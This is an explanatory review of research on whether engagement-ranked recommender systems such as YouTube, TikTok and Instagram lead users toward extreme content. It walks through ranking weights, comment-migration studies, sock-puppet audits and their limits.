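# Do engagement-optimized recommenders radicalize their users? The evidence and what it implies

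## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what "radicalize" means in this dispute

A recommender is the software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user. YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all depend on one because each holds far more material than anyone could look through. They rank items largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Critics say this ranking leads people toward extreme political videos and posts and turns some of them into radicals. Many researchers who have studied what real people watch disagree, and think the audience for extreme material mostly seeks it out. YouTube has drawn most of the accusations and much of the research.

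### From candidates to a ranked feed

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the machinery in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). When a user opens the app, a fast and rough first step cuts the platform's whole stock down to a few hundred candidates. On Twitter in 2023, according to Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a user who followed many people got about half of these candidates from accounts they followed and the rest from strangers. A slower model then takes each candidate and estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, share it, reply to it and so on. It works from past behavior, asking in effect how similar users responded to similar posts. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

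score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The platform puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed, after some adjustments, such as keeping one prolific poster from filling the whole screen. It then logs whether the user reacts or scrolls past, and uses the log as training data for the next round of predictions.

The model supplies the probabilities, but people choose the weights, and the weights matter a lot. Twitter published its own in 2023, the first major platform to do so, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. At first release a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. A revision soon cut the reply to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Here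 are three invented posts, scored with those weights and then with a reply worth no more than a retweet. (The real formula has more terms, including a heavy one for negative feedback.)

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of retweet | Chance of reply | Score, reply = 27 | Score, reply = 13.5 | Score, reply = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.390 | 0.255 | 0.130 |
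| News report | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Jab at the other party | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.040 | 1.135 | 0.595 | 0.095 |

The jab is the post this user is least likely to like, yet it ranks first by a wide margin under both of Twitter's weightings. It falls to last place only when replies get no extra weight, and it overtakes the holiday photo once a reply counts for slightly more than two retweets. This outcome doesn't require anyone at the company to have a view about party politics.

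YouTube instead ranks mainly by expected watch time, according to Narayanan. A video that one in twenty-five viewers opens and watches for twelve minutes is worth 0.48 minutes, so it ranks above one that one in ten opens and abandons after two minutes, which is worth 0.2. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clicks. It has since added viewer surveys and, from 2019, demoted what it calls borderline content. The basic template of ranking by predicted engagement has lasted. X published the code of its current feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

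### Why engagement is a proxy, and how the loop closes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they care about. A platform company cares about advertising revenue, users coming back, and perhaps users being glad they came. It can't measure any of these from one user's encounter with one post, but it can record a like.

The proxy usually tracks the goal, which is why companies use it, but sometimes the two diverge. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions a Facebook test in which extra notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year. He also uses ads showing earwax or toenail fungus to illustrate how a system that selects whatever scores best on a measure can have side effects nobody intended. If one person in a thousand clicks on such an ad out of morbid curiosity, the system counts a success and has no record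 of everyone else's disgust.

Retraining creates the feedback loop. What a user watches today shapes tomorrow's predictions, which shape what the user is shown tomorrow, and the log contains reactions only to things the system showed. Producers respond too. Narayanan estimates that content 10 percent more engaging than its neighbor might get a hundred times the reach, and people who make videos for a living notice this and adjust, so supply (what producers make available) shifts along with viewing. After enough rounds, a person's watch history reflects both their own demand (what they wanted when they came to the site) and what the recommender showed them, and separating the two is most of the difficulty in this field. Narayanan thinks YouTube's rabbit holes, chains of recommendations that grow narrower or more extreme, come from the interaction between the algorithm and its users rather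 than from either alone, and that researchers are not close to observing that interaction fully.

The loop doesn't inherently favor extremism, and could just as well lead to more and more cooking videos. The accusation also assumes that more extreme material holds attention better, at least for some people. YouTube denies that this is true on average, saying it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging than other content. But such material could still hold the attention of a minority of viewers very well.

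### How the accusation arose

O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* that YouTube's related-video lists tended to direct viewers of extreme-right videos to more of them. The charge reached newspapers later, and Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender in 2010 and 2011, did much to make it public. He wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. The goal seemed harmless to him then, and he later called the consequences unintended "but not unpredictable".

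In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that, when she searched YouTube for political content during the 2016 election, its recommendations were always more extreme than what she had started with. Columbia Journalism Review's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) reprinted a passage in which she compared the site to a restaurant that keeps serving more sugary and fatty food as its customers' tastes adjust. In *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called her exercise informal and unscientific, but pointed out that a Wall Street Journal investigation, done with a former YouTube engineer, had reached similar conclusions a month earlier. He attributed the pattern to human nature and YouTube's business model rather than a plot, so from early on the charge was that the site did great harm without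 intending to.

In June 2019 the Times put Kevin Roose's "The Making of a YouTube Radical" on its front page. It followed Caleb Cain, a college dropout who had watched thousands of videos and been drawn into the far right. WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019) recounts how Roose worked out the technical side from an obscure conference talk by a researcher at Google Brain, Google's AI research team. On PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, Cain began his account with depression, missed classes and a return home, so a lot was going on in his life besides the videos.

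The profile persuaded many readers but proves little. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) notes that YouTube has so many users, nearly two billion, that one can find an example of almost any behavior there. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger asks whether any way of recommending videos, by software or by humans, would have kept Cain from ever coming across Stefan Molyneux, a popular YouTuber at the time and one of the people Cain watched.

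### The 70 percent figure

People who think recommendations matter enormously often cite YouTube's own figure that they drive about 70 percent of viewing on the site. Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, gave the figure at the CES trade show in January 2018, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). A blog post titled *More than 70% of the time people spend watching videos on YouTube* had already repeated it by August 2017. Reporters have not been very careful with it. CBS News' *CES* (2018) printed "more than 75 percent" for the same remark, and Cheddar's *YouTube's Artificial Intelligence Keeps You Glued to the Screen* changed a share of time into a share of "viewed content". Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch* applied it to a billion hours of daily viewing, which gives 700 million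 hours. Chaslot's article has the same number, so his figure is probably a repetition of YouTube's claim rather than an independent measurement.

Mohan did not explain how the 70 percent figure was calculated, and it is unclear what counts as a recommendation. YouTube says its homepage mixes personalized suggestions with videos from channels the user subscribes to, so a subscriber's click on a new upload there might well count as recommendation-driven. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, cite a figure of 30 percent for the recommender's share of views, which need not conflict with Mohan's figure because his is a share of watch time. His figure also covers everything on the site, including music and football highlights, and does not measure viewing of extreme politics. The most serious problem for this dispute is that it measures how much viewing starts from a recommendation,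 not how much would disappear without recommendations. YouTube later explained its system without giving a percentage, saying only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search.

### Five claims inside one word

In ordinary speech, to radicalize someone is to change their convictions. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) start from a similar scholarly definition, in which a person's beliefs, feelings and behavior increasingly justify violence between groups. But they measure increased consumption of channels from the alt-right, a loose white-supremacist movement with a large online presence. They defend this choice partly on the ground that the perpetrators of recent terrorist attacks have invoked alt-right rhetoric. Since they cannot see who watched what, they use comments to track consumption. They therefore treat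 commenting as a sign of viewing, and viewing as a sign of conviction. This is a reasonable way to make the study feasible, but it means that a finding about comments is presented as a finding about radicalization.

At least five separate claims do so, and they call for different evidence.

1. The system recommends extreme content. An audit study can test this: researchers feed the platform controlled behavior, often through sock puppets (automated accounts or browsers that imitate users), and record what comes back. Many audits have skipped the imitation. Of the 23 studies that Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed, only four took account of personalization.
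2. Users follow those recommendations. No sock puppet can show this, because its designer decides what it clicks. It takes a panel study, which records the real browsing of a fixed group over time, including the referral, the page a user was on immediately before opening a video. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had four years of desktop browsing from 309,813 Americans.
3. Users watch more extreme content than they otherwise would. Referrals cannot settle this, since a fan may click on a homepage suggestion for a video he would have searched for anyway. The test needs a counterfactual, what the same user would have watched without the recommendations. Researchers can approach it by altering recommendations for randomly chosen people, or by having a sock puppet copy a real user's history and then obey only the recommender.
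4. Users' beliefs change. Viewing records are silent here, and Yesilada and Lewandowsky warn that the studies they call "radicalising" trace exposure to more radical videos whatever its consequences. The natural test is an experiment that assigns people to different feeds at random and surveys their opinions before and after.
5. Some users turn to violence. This is so rare that no feasible experiment would detect it, which leaves case histories and comparisons between places. Yesilada and Lewandowsky describe a Seattle man who killed his brother, believing him to be a reptilian alien, after his "likes" on YouTube had drifted from martial arts to conspiracy theories and the alt-right; they class such stories as anecdote. They also cite research in which crimes against refugees fell during local Facebook and internet outages. An outage takes away the whole platform, friends' posts included,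 so it cannot single out the ranking.

Evidence that a recommender offers extreme videos does not establish that it causes people to watch them, or that watching them changes people's opinions. Some users might ignore the videos, others might have found them without the recommender, and others might watch for hours and keep the opinions they already had.

### Who counts as extreme

To count extreme recommendations or views, researchers must first decide which content is extreme. They rarely classify each video separately. Ribeiro and colleagues had 330,925 videos, so they labeled channels instead. They took an initial set from an Anti-Defamation League report, a report by the research institute Data & Society and an unofficial membership website, and dropped any channel on which two annotations disagreed. They then found more channels through keyword searches and through links provided by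 YouTube or the creators themselves.

Ribeiro and colleagues sorted channels into three lists, plus mainstream and alternative media for comparison. Alt-right channels promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. "Alt-lite" creators disown white supremacy but flirt with related ideas, such as the "Great Replacement". The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects like race and IQ, often without endorsing extreme views. Ribeiro and colleagues treat only the alt-right as extreme and reserve that list for the most extreme creators. They regard the other two groups as possible gateways.

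The lists differ hugely in audience size. Joe Rogan's main channel, in the Intellectual Dark Web group, had about a billion views, roughly sixteen times as many as the most viewed alt-right channel. Applying the word "extreme" to the broad list as well as the narrow one extends it from a fringe to some of the most popular talk shows in America. Conservatives noticed this, and Knowles, in *Everything About The NYT ‘Making Of A YouTube Radical’ Piece Is Dishonest*, accused Roose of smearing mainstream commentators as far-right. Knowles had a stake in the matter because he was writing for the Daily Wire, whose channel is on the Intellectual Dark Web list, but his complaint about breadth is fair.

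Later work builds on these choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues merged the Ribeiro lists with a second set of 816 channels, which carried tags such as "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian", and sorted them all into six categories. They put most of the Intellectual Dark Web in "anti-woke", a separate category from "far right". In 2019 far-right channels took 0.30 percent of their panel's YouTube watch time and anti-woke channels 1.02 percent. Counting the anti-woke channels as extreme would therefore more than quadruple the extreme share, to 1.32 percent. Other studies draw the boundaries differently. O'Callaghan and colleagues counted populists and electoral parties such as UKIP as part of the extreme right. The review by Yesilada and Lewandowsky covers "problematic" content, and only nine of its 23 studies were mainly about extremist or radicalizing material. The rest dealt with topics like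 vaccines, pseudoscience and videos unsafe for children.

Labeling by channel has its own errors. Every video inherits its channel's label, so a far-right guest on an anti-woke show counts as anti-woke, and a white nationalist's holiday video would count as far right. Channels also change over the years, as journalists who compiled a list of 1,500 of them told the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Some of the most relevant videos are no longer available. YouTube's data service returned nothing for a fifth of the videos that Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel had watched, including everything from the terminated channel Infowars. The researchers had to estimate the missing labels with a statistical model trained partly on what the same people watched before and after those videos.

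## The case that recommendations lead toward extreme content

The strongest version of this case is that a recommender can lead some viewers to extreme content, not that it radicalizes the average viewer. A system that learns from what people watch will show someone who tries a few political videos more of the same, and some of the channels similar to those videos are extreme. Any one recommendation has only a small chance of leading to an extreme channel, but YouTube makes an enormous number of recommendations, and the people most likely to get the extreme ones already lean that way. Researchers have tested this case by tracking commenters over the years, mapping which channels YouTube recommends alongside each other, and running automated accounts.

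### Commenters who moved to the alt-right

Ribeiro and colleagues studied whether people who start with milder channels move to alt-right ones. They collected 72 million comments from nearly six million accounts on the 349 channels in their lists. They then identified accounts that had commented only on the two milder groups, the Intellectual Dark Web and the alt-lite, in a given period, and checked whether those accounts commented on alt-right videos in later years.

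Of the accounts that fit this description in 2017 and that the researchers could still trace in 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000, had by then commented on at least one alt-right video. Roughly 8 percent had commented on one or two alt-right videos, and 3 to 4 percent on three or more. Among accounts that had commented only on ordinary media channels, the shares were much lower, at about 4 percent and under 1 percent respectively.

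The researchers also traced the comment histories of the alt-right's audience. About 40 percent of the accounts commenting on alt-right channels in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups, the alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web, while the media channels never accounted for more than 6 percent. Most of these commenters came from the alt-lite, so if there is a gateway, it is probably channels like Paul Joseph Watson's rather than Joe Rogan's. Of the accounts with one or two alt-right comments, 23.3 percent had started with the alt-lite alone and 7.6 percent with the Intellectual Dark Web alone.

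Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, objected that hardly any viewers comment, and that those who do may be trolling. Their example is Jordan Peterson's most popular video, which had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments. Ribeiro and colleagues answer the point about trolling reasonably well, since they read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video. They are less convincing on whether commenters resemble viewers who don't comment. They defend comments as a measure partly by reporting nearly one comment for every five views on alt-right channels in 2018. That ratio can hardly hold for the group as a whole. Its sixteen biggest channels had about 274 million views in total, so the ratio would imply about 55 million comments from a small part of a collection that has 72 million in all.

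Alt-right channels posted little before 2016, so someone commenting in 2013 had few alt-right videos to comment on. If they commented on such videos later, they would look like a migrant even if their tastes had never changed. This probably inflates the apparent migration among earlier commenters, though not among those from 2017.

The comments don't show what led viewers to more extreme channels. A viewer might have followed a recommendation, a friend's link, or a guest from one show to another, and Ribeiro and colleagues say their work offers little insight into why the pipeline exists.

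### Two maps of what YouTube shows a stranger

To study the recommender itself, the same team repeatedly visited the channels between May and July 2019, without logging in, and recorded about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,000 channel recommendations. From these they built a graph of the channels, with arrows from one channel to another weighted by how often YouTube recommended the second on the first's pages. They then simulated a viewer who starts at a random channel, with popular channels more likely, and follows five arrows, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each starting group and counted how often the viewer reached a channel in a more extreme group.

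| Starting group | Group reached within five steps | Following channel recommendations | Following video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media | Alt-lite | just under 1% | 1.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |

The last row matters most. One walk in 25 from the alt-lite reached the alt-right through channel recommendations, but only one in 2,000 did through video recommendations. Channel recommendations appeared in a list on a channel's page, which a viewer who lets videos autoplay never sees. Even one in 2,000 is an overestimate, because more than three-quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the researchers' data, and the simulated viewer could not follow them.

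In the summer of 2019, a viewer with no watch history could rarely reach alt-right content by following recommended videos. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this, but add that YouTube may have promoted alt-right videos more widely before their study began, and that a small percentage of a very large audience is still many people.

Ledwich and Zaitsev drew a similar map and reached a much stronger conclusion. Every day they collected the recommendations that YouTube showed a logged-out visitor on 816 political channels. Three people watched and tagged the channels, and a tag counted if a majority agreed. To estimate how many times viewers saw a recommendation from channel A to channel B, they used this formula:

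impressions = (share of A's recommendations that go to B) × (A's views) × 10

The factor of 10 is the number of recommendations counted per video. A channel with 100,000 daily views therefore generates 1 million recommendation impressions a day, and if 5 percent of its recommendations lead to a particular other channel, that channel receives 50,000 of them.

Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations mostly led toward large mainstream outlets. Channels tagged "White Identitarian" or "Conspiracy" got almost no recommendations from anywhere. YouTube showed viewers of conspiracy channels 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan-right channels than it showed partisan-right viewers for conspiracy channels, and Fox News received over half of all recommendations to the partisan right. The recommender did have some tendency to keep people within the same type of channel, with 51 percent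 of recommendations on center-left mainstream channels leading to others like them. But Ledwich and Zaitsev rejected the claims that YouTube favors the right, exposes people to more extreme material than they would otherwise see, or leads mainstream viewers to the far right. They argued that the recommender worked against extremists and that responsibility lay with the people who make and watch the videos.

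The dispute that followed was about personalization. Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to use very different criteria for logged-in users, citing a paper by YouTube's engineers. McCann's *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* rewrites their abstract so that every finding applies only to people who are new to the site and have no viewing history. McCann correctly points out that the engineers' paper describes recommendations based on a user's watch history. Ledwich and Zaitsev themselves reported noticing that recommendations became more personalized with each video watched.

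The criticism applies equally to the walks of Ribeiro and colleagues, who didn't log in either. Researchers still cite the two studies as opposites, as *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) does. But the only thing both teams measured directly was how often YouTube recommended the most extreme channels' videos to logged-out users, and both found that it almost never did.

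Early results were less reassuring for accounts with a history of activity than for those without one. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* tested accounts with a history on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a network popular with the far right, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content after an account had engaged with far-right material. Ledwich and Zaitsev returned to the subject in 2022 with a third author, this time using personalized accounts, and found moderate filter bubbles, meaning recommendations that mostly match what the user already watches.

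### A hundred thousand trained sock puppets

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of personalized recommendations, reported in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They used 100,000 sock puppets that weren't logged in but that YouTube could still recognize by their cookies. They assigned each puppet to one of five political groups, from very left to very right, and had it watch 100 random videos from that group for 30 seconds each. They then recorded the videos YouTube showed on the puppet's homepage. Finally, they started the puppet on a random political video and had it follow the up-next recommendation 20 times, much as autoplay would.

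The puppets ran into about 400,000 different videos, far too many for people to sort by hand. So the researchers used Twitter. They found the people who had tweeted each video and checked which well-known partisan figures those people followed. With R for the number of right-wing figures and L for the number of left-wing ones:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The slant score runs from −1 to +1. If the people tweeting a video follow 18 right-wing figures and 2 left-wing ones, its slant is 16/20, or +0.8. Anything from +0.6 up counts as very right. If they follow 12 right-wing figures and 8 left-wing ones, the slant is +0.2, which is just enough to count as right. The researchers gave a video no score if the people tweeting it followed 12 or fewer of these figures.

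Scoring each video has an advantage over labeling whole channels, since a pro-Trump clip on CNN gets its own score. But the score depends on who shares the video, not on its content, so "extreme" here means that the audience is one-sided. A routine campaign speech that only Republicans tweet could score as high as a white nationalist's monologue.

A puppet's history clearly affected its homepage recommendations. The top recommendation was very right 65.5 percent of the time for very-right puppets and very left 58.0 percent of the time for very-left puppets. Across the eight suggestions visible without scrolling, those figures fell to 48.0 and 33.6 percent. The top recommendation still came from the right about one time in six for very-left puppets, and from the left about one time in twelve for very-right puppets.

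If recommendations lead users down a rabbit hole, the share of extreme videos should rise along the up-next trail. For very-right puppets, very-right videos were 1.7 times as common at the first step as among the starting videos, and about 1.37 times as common at the twentieth. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos stayed about level. Haroon and colleagues rightly call the 37 percent increase on the right far from trivial, but the share was highest at the first step. That looks more like a system immediately going back to its existing data about the user.

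The videos also did not get much more one-sided. Over the whole trail, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched went from +0.77 to +0.79, and the equivalent average on the very-left side went from −0.75 to −0.79. With this many puppets, even shifts this small are statistically significant, but the researchers do not think they matter to democracy. Puppets in the three middle groups showed no such shift. However, the measure had limited room to rise because it averages only videos that already score above 0.6. On the right, it could have risen by at most 0.23, whatever YouTube recommended.

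The most worrying result comes from a different test, in which Haroon and colleagues counted how often YouTube recommended 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. They had not used any of these channels in training. The channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then declined. Over the whole trail, 36.1 percent of the puppets received at least one such recommendation. The figure was 40 percent for very-right puppets and 32 percent even for those in the left and center groups. Very-right puppets received 22,146 of these recommendations, compared with 16,101 for center puppets.

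The doubling within ten steps is the closest thing to a rabbit hole in the study. But the 36.1 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a rare event has many chances to happen over twenty steps. If every step carried a constant 2 percent chance of a problematic recommendation, about a third of all trails would contain at least one, even with no drift toward extreme content.

The label "problematic" is also broad. It covers white nationalists and QAnon, the conspiracy movement built around supposed secret messages from a government insider. It also covers the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists, religious conservatives and critics of "social justice", categories that in the original lists include Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and the Marxist economist Richard Wolff. A viewer who gets a Joe Rogan interview after a Fox News clip counts toward the 36.1 percent. The meaning of that figure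 depends heavily on how many of the recommendations were of that kind and how many led to people like Richard Spencer.

Haroon and colleagues strengthened their case with two smaller tests. In the first, they trained about thirty puppets only on Fox News and about thirty only on MSNBC, and both groups also got a growing proportion of problematic recommendations. In the second, they trained about thirty puppets on a balanced mix of 40 percent very left, 40 percent very right and 20 percent center, and YouTube gave them homepages that leaned heavily right. The researchers concluded from this and the other differences between left and right that the recommender has a right-wing bias.

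### The same puppets, described twice

Most of these results had appeared a year earlier in a preprint with a harsher message. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) states in its abstract that YouTube directs users, especially those on the right, to "ideologically biased and increasingly radical content". The published abstract instead states that "we do not find meaningful increases in ideological extremity". Both versions report 15,323,930 videos watched, so the change does not come from new data collection.

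| | 2022 preprint | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant along the trail, furthest-right puppets | +0.78 to +0.83 | +0.77 to +0.79 |
| Average slant along the trail, furthest-left puppets | −0.80 to −0.86 | −0.75 to −0.79 |
| Own-side videos at step 20 compared with the start, right | 1.37 times | about 1.37 times |
| Own-side videos at step 20 compared with the start, left | 1.32 times | about level |

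Some of the numbers shrank, which suggests the team revised how it scored or grouped the videos. But the interpretation changed more. A shift of 0.05 on a scale two units long was already small in 2022, yet the preprint presented it as a key finding that supported fears of radicalization.

The results for centrist puppets also changed between the preprint and the article. In the preprint, their homepages leaned very slightly left, with a median slant of −0.04. In the article, 44 percent of their top recommendations are right or very right, which is part of its evidence for right-wing bias. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a political lean that depends so much on the choice of measure is weak evidence. Anyone who cites this audit as proof of a rabbit hole is probably relying on the preprint's findings.

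### A left lean, and a count of 23 studies

Within months, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) found the opposite lean in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. They used only 360 bots, but gave each one a real Google account with its own phone number and ran them on 36 identical phones connected to the United States. Each bot first watched 30 videos from one of six political classes, which ran from far left to far right and included a separate "anti-woke" class. It then watched 30 more, which for most bots came from a different class. Finally, it watched another 30 videos, each time choosing the one at the top of its homepage.

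Before a bot had watched anything, only 3 percent of its recommendations were news or politics. Of the political ones, 51 percent were center, 42 percent left, 6 percent right and none far right. Once a bot started watching, most of its political recommendations matched its political class. But bots that watched ordinary right-wing videos got almost no far-right recommendations, and a radicalization pipeline depends most on that step from right-wing to far-right videos.

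Far-right histories also wore off quickly. A bot with one had to watch an average of 1.2 videos from another class before that class permanently outnumbered the far right on its homepage. Moving from far left to far right took 29 videos, and bots that started in any of the other four classes hadn't reached the far right after 30. Bots that always took the top recommendation tended to end up in the center and were least likely to stay at the two extremes. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that YouTube steers people away from both extremes, and more strongly from the far right. They repeated the test on the two extremes six months later and found the same asymmetry.

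The two teams may disagree about the lean partly because they defined "left" differently. Ibrahim and colleagues used channel labels from earlier studies, which count late-night talk shows as left. YouTube recommends these shows to all sorts of people because they are popular, and each recommendation adds to the left's share. Haroon and colleagues scored videos by who tweeted them, so they could easily have classified the same clips differently.

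The two audits agree much more closely on whether recommendations move users toward the extremes. Both teams found that the recommender gives people more of what they watch and does little to push them beyond it, even though they used different bots, labels and training. Both also ran their audits years after YouTube began demoting borderline content in 2019, so they did not test the system that Tufekci criticized in her March 2018 article.

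The older studies look worse for YouTube. Yesilada and Lewandowsky counted 14 of their 23 studies as implicating the recommender in pathways to problematic content, seven as mixed, and two, Ledwich and Zaitsev's paper and the browsing study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, as clearing it. In one of the 14, a team simulated viewers starting from harmless videos and estimated an 18.8 percent chance of meeting at least one incel video within five steps. (Incels are men who blame women and society for their lack of a partner, and a few have committed mass murder.) Another team started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses and reached conspiracy theories. A third found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism.

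The count of 14 to two is less decisive than it sounds, because the reviewers defined a pathway very broadly. Their definition includes any case in which YouTube recommends further problematic videos from a video that is itself problematic. A recommender that gives flat-earthers more flat-earth videos therefore meets the definition even if it never shows them to anyone else. This is a reasonable concern, but it differs from the move from moderate to extreme content that most people have in mind. The reviewers also treated all the studies as equally good, and they searched the literature in late 2020, before either of the large personalized audits existed.

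Six of the seven studies on extremist content implicated YouTube. The two on radicalization, by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev, disagreed with each other. In one of the studies with mixed results, former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot and his co-authors tracked conspiracy recommendations over time and saw them decline, though people who started from a conspiracy video still got more of them. In a newer review, summarized by its publisher Inderscience (2025), Almeida, Garcia and Simões note that challenges remain despite YouTube's policy changes and fact-checking.

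### Teenage boys' accounts and short-video feeds

Nearly all this work concerns ordinary YouTube, where a recommendation is a thumbnail and the viewer has to click it or let autoplay run. On TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, the next video starts by itself when the user swipes, so people see a few seconds of everything the system picks. If recommendations can lead people to content they didn't mean to watch, it should happen in these feeds.

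Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024), in *Recommending Toxicity*, tested this at Dublin City University with ten blank smartphones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. According to the paper's summary, two accounts on each platform posed as boys of 16 and 18 who looked for gym videos, sports and video games. Two more posed as boys of the same ages who looked for content from the "manosphere", the online world of anti-feminist influencers such as Andrew Tate. A fifth account searched for nothing in particular.

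The Irish Times' *Teenage boys ‘bombarded’ with misogynist content within minutes of signing up* (2024) reported that all the male accounts got anti-feminist or other extremist videos within 23 minutes, whether or not they had looked for them. The Irish Examiner's *Children fed toxic content by social media algorithms, study finds* put the earliest case at two minutes and reported that the "vast majority" of videos were toxic after two hours and 32 minutes. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, reported that on TikTok most accounts began with no toxic recommendations, and that by the fifth round the account for a 16-year-old with ordinary interests had the highest share, 56 percent. That is not a vast majority, but the phrase may fit Shorts better, since RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the Shorts accounts got more of this material than the TikTok ones.

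It is disturbing that a phone set up to look like it belonged to a boy who likes the gym ended up with a feed like that. The speed is hard to explain by demand, since there was no real boy with preferences. But the same press reports add that the number of such videos rose rapidly once an account showed interest by watching them. The later percentages therefore describe the feed of a boy who keeps watching what he gets. A boy who swipes past Andrew Tate gives the system a different signal, and the experiment doesn't show what his feed would look like after two hours.

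The study also used only one phone for each type of account on each platform, so chance could have strongly affected any single percentage. The finding that every male account got such videos is more reliable than the 56 percent figure. The coding was broad, grouping far-right videos with misogyny, anti-transgender rhetoric and "toxic masculinity". Much of this is nasty but not politically extreme in the sense used by the YouTube studies.

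The advocacy group Reset Tech Australia ran a similar live test for *Youth Radicalisation on YouTube Shorts* and described its account as in a "deep rabbit hole" after half an hour. The two tests are not fully independent, because the Dublin researchers borrowed from Reset's method and thanked its team for advice.

In two 2026 reports, the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, makes the same charge against Instagram. For *Engineered Exposure* (2026), published in March, its researchers documented 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram had recommended over 96 hours. The posts had more than 5.3 million likes, and the group estimates that they reached 150 to 280 million users. According to Jewish Insider (2026), one of the accounts involved was an AI-generated rabbi who spread conspiracy theories about Jews and had more than 1.4 million followers.

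These numbers show that antisemitic posts on Instagram are popular and that Instagram recommends them to someone, but not how often an ordinary user sees one. Estimating that would require knowing how many other posts the researchers scrolled past and what their accounts had watched before. The group began its investigation because it had already noticed such recommendations. That is a good reason to investigate, but it makes the sample unlikely to be typical.

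Combat Antisemitism Movement's June study, *Algorithmic Escalation* (2026), has a better design. It used two new accounts, one interested in wellness and "biohacking" and the other in fitness and discipline, in 45-minute sessions on three days in May. Both followed only mainstream creators. They did not like, share or comment on anything, according to The Times of Israel's *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says*. Both feeds still moved from harmless self-improvement posts to antisemitic ones, including Nazi propaganda.

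*Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* (Benson, 2026) quotes Oliver Marks, the watchdog's research director, as saying, "You don't have to search for antisemitic content to find it on Instagram." Two accounts are enough to support that claim, since a single example would do, but they can't support his further claim that users in general are guided toward such material if they engage with normal self-improvement posts. An account also isn't neutral just because its user presses no buttons, since time spent on a post is itself engagement. A researcher who pauses on a Nazi video to take notes therefore gives the software much the same signal as someone who enjoys it.

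The study does illustrate how such a path could arise without anyone wanting it. The Combat Antisemitism Movement itself asks whether Instagram creates these pathways unintentionally. If some people who watch videos about discipline and cold showers also watch videos about secret elites, a system that makes predictions from the behavior of similar users will connect the two.

### What a bot that accepts everything can show

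All of these sock-puppet tests, whether the accounts are automated or staged, show what a platform offers and not what people watch. Haroon and colleagues concede that their audit shows what would happen if users always followed the up-next recommendation, as their puppets did. In *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023), Manoel Ribeiro praised the audit's quality and scale but warned that the puppets had no real viewing histories and that real users "do not blindly follow recommendations".

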